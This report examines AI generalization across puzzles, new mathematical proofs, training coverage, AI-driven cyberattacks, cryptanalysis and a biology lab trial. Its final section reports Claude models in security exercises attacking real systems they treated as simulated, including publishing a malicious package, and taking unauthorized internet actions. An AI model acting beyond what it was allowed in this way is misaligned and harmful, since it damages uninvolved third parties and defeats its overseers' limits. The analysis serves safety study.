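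But a model can find a passage without having learned from it, and notes suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. Anyone can write down which key rotates a piece in a game, but a translator who has worked with one author for ten years would struggle to write down everything that makes her tenth translation better than her first. Sutton's big world hypothesis is about knowledge like the translator's, which builds up over years of work with particular people.

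Developers could turn what a model learns in context into changes in its weights. The remedy from Lampinen and colleagues does this on a small scale by having a model work out the consequences of some facts and then training it on those consequences. Test-time training also changes the weights, but competitors use it to solve the current puzzle rather than to build skill across puzzles. Repeated updates can also damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

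A longer version of ARC-AGI-3 could measure whether such methods work. A model would play a hundred new games, and its developers could update its weights after each one but could not keep any notes or history. The experimenters would then test the model on altered versions of the early games and compare how many actions it needed with how many were needed by people who had played the same hundred games.

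## Judging whether new mathematical results show generalization beyond training data

ARC-AGI-3's designers worked hard to keep their games out of the training data. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because nobody has the answer until someone solves them, and AI models solved hundreds in 2026. A mathematician used a Claude model to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Two days later, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude whether experts had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that it was still open, so it had evidently not learned the answer in training.

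If a model correctly proves a new result, it can't have simply recalled the answer. It also can't have relied on most shortcuts, because a rule that works only in typical cases leaves a gap in the proof. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every logical step and reject proofs with gaps. But the model may still have recalled all the techniques and only combined them, so how much the result shows about generalization depends on what was new in the proof.

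### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid gives more pairs if the unit is a longer distance that occurs in many directions. Because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid fivefold turns these into unit distances, which gives about 6n pairs.

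Erdős arranged n points so that n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs were one unit apart, where C is a constant, by choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

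Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. OpenAI (2026) explains that the proof replaces them with richer number systems called number fields. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model's proof uses a fixed set of primes in an infinite sequence of number systems of growing degree, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to write each number. An ordinary prime splits into more and more factors in these systems, and the factors supply the extra unit distances.

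Nine mathematicians checked the proof and commented on it in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Sawin explained that people had missed the idea because replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single number system gives Erdős's old result again, so there was no sign that a sequence of number systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic". Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

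The proof used old tools, however. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build such sequences of number systems, and coding theorists had used them since the 1980s. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes only two earlier results, both from this older theory. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

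### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps that are reversible near every point, meaning that inputs close to each other always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, any such map is reversible as a whole, so no two inputs anywhere share an output.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a map that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the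 question.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find this map. For the map to be reversible near every point, 1,329 coefficients in a certain formula must all be zero, but each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians later found a simpler explanation, which Tao sets out. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Different pairs can give the same cubic, since (x − 1) times (x − 2)(x − 3) equals (x − 2) times (x − 1)(x − 3), so the cubic alone doesn't show which pair produced it. But if the original pair is known and the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly. It is then still clear which root belongs to the linear expression, provided the original two expressions have no root in common. The multiplication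 can therefore be reversed near such a known pair, even though it can't be reversed in general.

The remaining step is to cut this example down to three dimensions so that the set of allowed pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of cut works, though Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. The ingredients are close to school algebra, but nobody had combined them this way. As with the unit distances, this is a new use of familiar material, but the role of human prompting is less clear here.

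### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose someone has to colour the points of a network, and each link has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If every rule can be satisfied at once, finding a solution is easy. The person picks a colour for one point, follows the links to colour the rest, and starts again with another colour if two rules conflict. This method stops working if even 1 percent of the rules have to be broken.

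In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured, roughly, that with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell networks where 99 percent of the rules can hold from networks where at most 1 percent can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If the conjecture is true, then for many practical problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard.

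OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026, along with a version checked in Lean. Proofs of this kind depend on a code, which is a way to record a colour with enough redundancy that a few random checks will reveal an inconsistency. The usual "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour, which takes 1,024 bits when there are ten possible colours.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, and thought a more natural code might work too.

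Human specialists had also been inventing codes for this purpose. In September, Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students heard rumours of OpenAI's proof and rushed to release a weaker result. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) that their result also used a new error-correcting code and came out of seven years of work.

This result is the hardest of the three to explain as a new use of old tools. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the nine people who commented on the unit distance result, at first misheard that the model had proved Erdős right, and spent an evening thinking that mathematicians might soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by luck, while a proof seemed to him to require a major new idea. The Unique Games result is a proof, and so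 is the result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers that Alpöge proved with Anthropic's models in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

### What recombination and selection can explain

Supporters of the deficit view can argue that models succeed by knowing more techniques than any one person and trying more combinations of them. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the right experts would have found the unit distance counterexample in about the same time if they had looked for one. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, since most people thought Erdős was right.

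Mathematicians mostly recombine known ideas too. Wood herself says that applying ideas from one field to another often produces powerful results. A new combination of familiar parts is still outside the training data, so handling it correctly is generalization. To show that models generalize worse than people, one would have to show that people can make combinations further from anything known than models can.

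Gowers suggests a way to measure this distance. He imagines giving experts hints, such as "look for a counterexample", until they can reconstruct the proof. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits to write down, and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly

difficulty = 2^k + t

The first term is there because experts without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits of hints replace about a thousand attempts, and 30 bits replace about a billion. A model that can try a thousand times as many leads as a person therefore gains only ten bits, which could explain proofs that need short hints but not proofs that need long ones.

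Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs fairly short hints, which fits the deficit view. The new code in the Unique Games proof might need much longer hints, but nobody has measured the length needed for either proof. Gowers also saw no obvious sign that models explore possible hints much less efficiently than people do.

Selection is another reason for caution. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372, about 9 percent. Luck can't explain these successes, because a random argument has almost no chance of being a valid proof. But a model could reach 9 percent either by solving only the problems closest to known methods or by having a modest chance on any problem. The first would be much better evidence for a generalization deficit.

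The model received most of the problems in a single prompt, so people did not guide it with hints along the way. Some results that year did involve human guidance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that researchers still supply the initial strategies.

### Why success varies between kinds of work

Mathematical proofs can also be checked exactly, unlike work in most other fields, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it only for valid proofs. Success in mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would do work in which mistakes are harder to detect.

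EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. These estimates vary by task.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The company's agents were estimated to succeed at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. The lower figure may seem odd, given that one of the company's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

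Thin coverage in the training data could explain this, because code for serving a very large model depends on the company's own hardware and software, and little of it is public. Missing feedback could explain it equally well, because a fault may appear only when many people use the system at once, so neither training nor the agent's own tests would reveal it. The tasks may also simply be harder.

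An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent better tests without new training. If its success rate rose sharply, feedback was the main problem. GPT-5.4 followed this pattern in Brainfuck, solving almost all the problems once it could run its programs freely and choose its own method. If better tests made little difference but examples of similar code did, the problem was coverage.

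### Training only on texts from before a discovery

A model trained on today's literature has access to tools that took people decades to develop. As a cleaner test, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposes training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version, in which the training texts stop at 1901 and the model has to derive the results in Einstein's 1905 papers.

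Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions in general relativity but could not come up with the assumptions. Very few observations pointed to them, so Einstein could not have found them by generalizing from data. The mathematical results don't refute this, because the models received a precise question and didn't need assumptions beyond the accepted axioms.

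Small versions of the test already exist. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens of old text, then trained with RL on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. For example, the model reads about evidence for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to explain why the old theory fails. The model scored 0.58 on a physics test, and a later version did better. This task is much easier than Hassabis's test, since someone who knows the answer has already picked out the crucial observation.

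Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard 22-billion-token model was trained on some text from after 1900, so there is now a separate version trained without that text.

With 13 billion parameters, talkie is the largest such model its makers knew of. *Introducing talkie* says they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* reports that its makers measured how surprising later knowledge was to the model, gave it programming tasks and compared it with a twin trained on modern text. They too had trouble with leaks. Testing talkie can't show whether a model could infer relativity without having read about it, because books from before 1931 discuss relativity at length.

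Failure on Hassabis's test would be hard to interpret because there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train a strong reasoner. GLM-5 was trained on about 110 times as much text as talkie. A model trained on too little text would be expected to fail even if needing more data doesn't mean generalizing worse. Developers could reduce the problem by adding computer-generated puzzles that contain no knowledge of physics, much as Lee and colleagues used grid patterns to prepare a model for language.

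Success would be much stronger evidence, though critics could still call it recombination of existing ideas. By 1911 the curved geometry that Einstein needed was over 50 years old, and he had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Researchers would therefore have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new idea. They could also test the model on many smaller discoveries instead of one famous one, giving it hints one at a time and recording how many it needs for each.

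## Whether broad training coverage is enough for dangerous competence

Even if the deficit view is right and networks will always be worse than people at handling unfamiliar situations, they could still be dangerous if causing harm mostly takes familiar steps. Similarly, a burglar who can open only the ten most common kinds of lock can still break into many houses.

One way to judge a particular danger is to list the steps of the harmful task, estimate how many are close to the training data, and consider how the model would handle the rest. A model that gets stuck on the unfamiliar steps is much less dangerous than one that notices its mistake and tries something else. Even a rough estimate shows what the danger depends on, though nobody can make a precise one, because developers keep most of their training data secret and researchers have no agreed measure of closeness.

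### How fast more data covers rare situations

Situations in use probably have a long tail of rare types, like the bird photographs in Feldman's theory. Suppose the k-th most common situation has a frequency of C/k^a, where C is a constant and a, which must be above 1, measures how quickly situations become rare. After n training cases, a model will probably have seen any situation whose expected number of appearances, nC/k^a, is at least 1. That covers the K most common situations, where K = (nC)^(1/a). The frequencies of all the rarer ones add up to an amount roughly proportional to 1/K^(a−1), so

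unseen share ∝ 1/n^((a−1)/a)

| a | Effect of 1,000 times more data on the unseen share | Extra data needed to cut the unseen share tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Falls 1.9-fold | 100 billion times |
| 1.5 | Falls 10-fold | 1,000 times |
| 2 | Falls 32-fold | 100 times |

At the growth rate Epoch AI gives for language datasets, a thousandfold increase would take just over five years. Nobody has measured *a* for legal disputes or software bugs, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

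The formula assumes that each situation is as common in training as in use. A developer who knows which situations are missing can do better by creating them, as Waymo does by simulating rare events. The formula also doesn't imply that the model fails in every unseen situation. The models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 had not seen its private games before.

### How a few unfamiliar steps affect a long task

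If 1 percent of steps are unfamiliar and each one makes the attempt fail, the chance of finishing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Whether starting again helps depends on why the steps are unfamiliar. If they result from chance details that change between attempts, five attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. If the task has a fixed step that the model can't do, every attempt will fail there, and the model can do only about 37 percent of such tasks, however many times it tries.

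Retrying a single step is more effective than starting again, provided the model can tell that it has failed.

| What the model can do at an unfamiliar step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing that works | 37% |
| One try, which works half the time | 61% |
| Up to five tries, each working half the time | 97% |
| Up to 20 tries, each working a tenth of the time | 89% |

Without feedback, the model in the last row would never make a second try, and its chance of finishing would be 40 percent. If it gets feedback but each failed try has a 20 percent chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, it finishes 52 percent of the time.

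The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6. If all the steps were equally hard, the failure rate per step would have fallen only from 3.7 to 1.6 percent. On a 100-step task, the same improvement would raise the success rate from 2 to 20 percent. (Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates, and real steps are not equally hard.)

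More computing power allows more tries. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget for an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to raise it. A new attempt can sometimes build on an earlier one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using a different model's earlier progress.

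An attacker who doesn't care which target falls can also succeed by trying many. Suppose only 1 percent of organizations have a weakness that the model knows how to exploit. An attack on one organization chosen in advance will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 500 is vulnerable is 99.3 percent. Poor generalization therefore protects a specific, well-defended target much better than it protects everyone.

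### Whether developers can buy enough coverage

Patel's case for coverage in *The data black hole at the center of AI* depends on spreading the cost of training over billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, because one person can work on only one project at a time. But if a developer spent $100 million teaching a model a skill that was then used a billion times, the training would cost 10 cents per use. Patel takes the revenue of AI companies as evidence that covering common tasks in training is enormously valuable, even without human-level sample efficiency.

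People who misuse a model don't pay to train it. Many steps in an attack on a network are also part of ordinary programming, system administration or authorized security testing, so developers have commercial reasons to cover them in training.

Coverage of common tasks is less useful in jobs where rare situations matter most. Suppose a model handles 99 percent of situations well, but the stakes are 100 times higher in each of the rest. The remaining 1 percent then accounts for about half of the total stakes. That is a good reason not to let the model run a power station alone. The same weakness offers less protection against misuse, because an attacker can abandon a difficult target and try an easier one.

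Patel doubts that broad training coverage is enough for every job, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He says AI companies plan to handle the remaining jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that worked, the deficit in sample efficiency would be temporary even if every current model had it. Patel leaves open whether models that lack human sample efficiency can do the necessary research.

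The same procedure can be applied to AI research as to a harmful task. Writing training code, running experiments and reading the results are familiar steps, and OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks unaided. A small experiment quickly shows whether a new method reduces the loss, but testing whether the method still works at full scale is much more expensive. It is also hard to tell whether a better score means better generalization, as with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Coming up with the new idea is the least certain step, though the recent proofs show that models can supply ideas when they have a precise question and an exact way to check the answer.

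In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave 90 percent odds that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel objected that stressing verification suggests a lack of faith in the models' generalization, since people get good at both verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks. Amodei replied that models already apply much of what they learn on verifiable tasks to other tasks. If they apply only part of it, automated research would advance fastest on whatever it can measure easily, which does not include generalization to unforeseen situations.

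### Familiar attacks on many targets

Recent cyberattacks fit the coverage argument closely. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers had adopted software that lets AI agents carry out an attack, and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

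The agents were faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. One would expect these advantages from a system with good training coverage and cheap retries, and none of them requires it to handle anything unfamiliar. The NCSC added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so the victims were mostly organizations with ordinary weaknesses.

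AI models have also broken into real organizations by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports that Claude used basic techniques, including exploiting weak passwords.

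Better-defended networks are a harder test of coverage. The AI Security Institute's simulated network Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

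The models had to find routes that the designers had not prepared, so memorizing a standard solution would not have been enough, though they may still have combined familiar weaknesses. The conditions helped them, since nobody was watching the network, a setup error gave them a head start, and the institute had turned off the safeguards in the public versions.

Live defenders can make an attack less familiar to the model while it is happening. They can change the network and, like the people who beat KataGo, look for situations the model handles badly. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when an automated defender changed a network's rules during attacks, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent. The company promotes its own defensive software, so this result needs independent confirmation. RAND also expects tests on passive targets to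 become too easy soon, and recommends adding defenders who detect and counter attacks.

Other evidence suggests that current models have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra averaged 100 percent on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 52 percent on evasion, which tests whether a model can avoid detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's tests, it scored 100 percent on a set of known software flaws but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. That drop could mean that the model depends on familiar cases, as the deficit view predicts, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

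A model could do a lot of damage without overcoming these limits. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" only if it can break into many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this standard. But most of the attacks the NCSC described would fall far below it, because they involved neither hardened targets nor novel strategies.

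Defenders benefit from coverage too. The Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), and AI is helping people find and repair flaws faster than before. Attackers' agents are also easy to detect for now, because their thorough searches create a lot of suspicious activity. But the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because organizations can't yet rely on autonomous defences. An attacker can let an agent make a hundred mistakes on someone else's network, while a company that allowed as many on its own might shut down its business.

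### An attack that needed a new idea

The attack on HAWK went beyond familiar weaknesses. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, acknowledges the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

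The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use, so the attack was useful research rather than a real threat. But a model that could do the same to a scheme already in use would be dangerous.

Most of the steps were familiar, such as reading the literature, doing mathematics and running experiments. The unfamiliar step was finding a particular symmetry in the structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether HAWK's structure had one that was feasible to find. Two copies of the model worked on the idea. One gave up on it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

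More than one copy of Mythos could try the same step, and feedback was easy to get, because a program can run the attack and check whether it recovers the key. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mainly gave advice on project management. Even if Mythos generalizes worse than a leading cryptographer, it still found something that the reviewers had missed.

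In a second project, the model's task was to improve attacks on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first it made no serious attempt because it treated the task as impossible. That view is common in writing about AES, so the model may have learned it there. A few short messages telling it to look for new ideas were enough to change its approach. It eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though the attack is still far too slow to use and doesn't affect the full cipher.

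This time the result was hard to check because the attack was too slow to run. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, and people had to do most of the work that a program had done for HAWK. A criminal would have the same problem with any attack they couldn't test.

### Steps that need hands

Many steps in biology take place in a laboratory, where mistakes can stay hidden for days. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. Everyone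 worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 and 12 percent. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Videos can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them, which is difficult to learn from text. The models also often got details wrong in a task that required choosing specific materials, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such mistakes.

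The deficit view could explain part of this result. Text covers what to do in a laboratory much better than how the work looks and feels, and a participant might find out only days later that something had gone wrong. But the models could have provided more useful information than the participants got from them. For example, 40 percent of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to assess. The weakness may have been in the interaction between beginners and models rather than in the models' ability to generalize.

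The result also doesn't show that the models were useless. People with access to them reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages at higher rates than people without access. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of those with access succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing them.

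Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models have improved much since mid-2025, and some now work with tools designed for biology. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would add steps to a real attempt. The result is somewhat reassuring about beginners working alone with the models of that time, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognize a bad answer and already have the manual skills.

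### When skill carries over but caution does not

In all these cases, failing to generalize would make the system less dangerous because it would leave the harmful task unfinished. But poor generalization can create a danger when a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation and loses the restraint that made them safe.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave a simple example of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end. They used the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its behaviour serves the wrong goal.

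During training, getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward, so the agent had learned the shortcut of running to the end. It still avoided pits, so it had not generalized worse in every respect. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels reduced the problem, so variety in the data helped here too.

Caution may be especially likely to fail in this way. Almost every RL task rewards skill, but only tasks that can be completed in a harmful way can test restraint. An agent that practises attacks in simulations can also learn that nothing it breaks belongs to anyone. In a closed simulation, "attack whatever you can reach" works as well as "attack only what you have permission to attack".

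Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 resemble this. In security exercises, Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic explained in its first report in July that when the models reached real systems, they treated those systems as part of the exercise. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

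The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission because the company shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped when it realized its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it published a malicious package in a public software repository, and fifteen real systems installed it.

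A person told that an exercise was simulated might also have continued for a while, so Anthropic investigated whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the exercise, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could recognize a real system but tended to explain away the signs while pursuing a task. When the researchers reran the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

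Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, not to goal misgeneralization. Both explanations could be true, because a model could have learned during training that it gets rewarded for assuming it is in a simulation and continuing. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its RL training, but its rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. The company also found no single root cause.

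The misconfiguration can't explain everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after being deliberately given access. In the four earlier incidents, the models were trying to finish the exercise, which is why their technical skill made things worse. They did not hide what they were doing or pursue goals of their own.

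Broader training seems to help with caution as it does with skill. When Anthropic added more training environments designed to teach good behaviour, biased reasoning became less common on a test the model had not trained on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

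Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A gap in caution can go unnoticed until the model succeeds at something it should not have done, whereas developers can find a gap in skill fairly easily because the model fails at its task.
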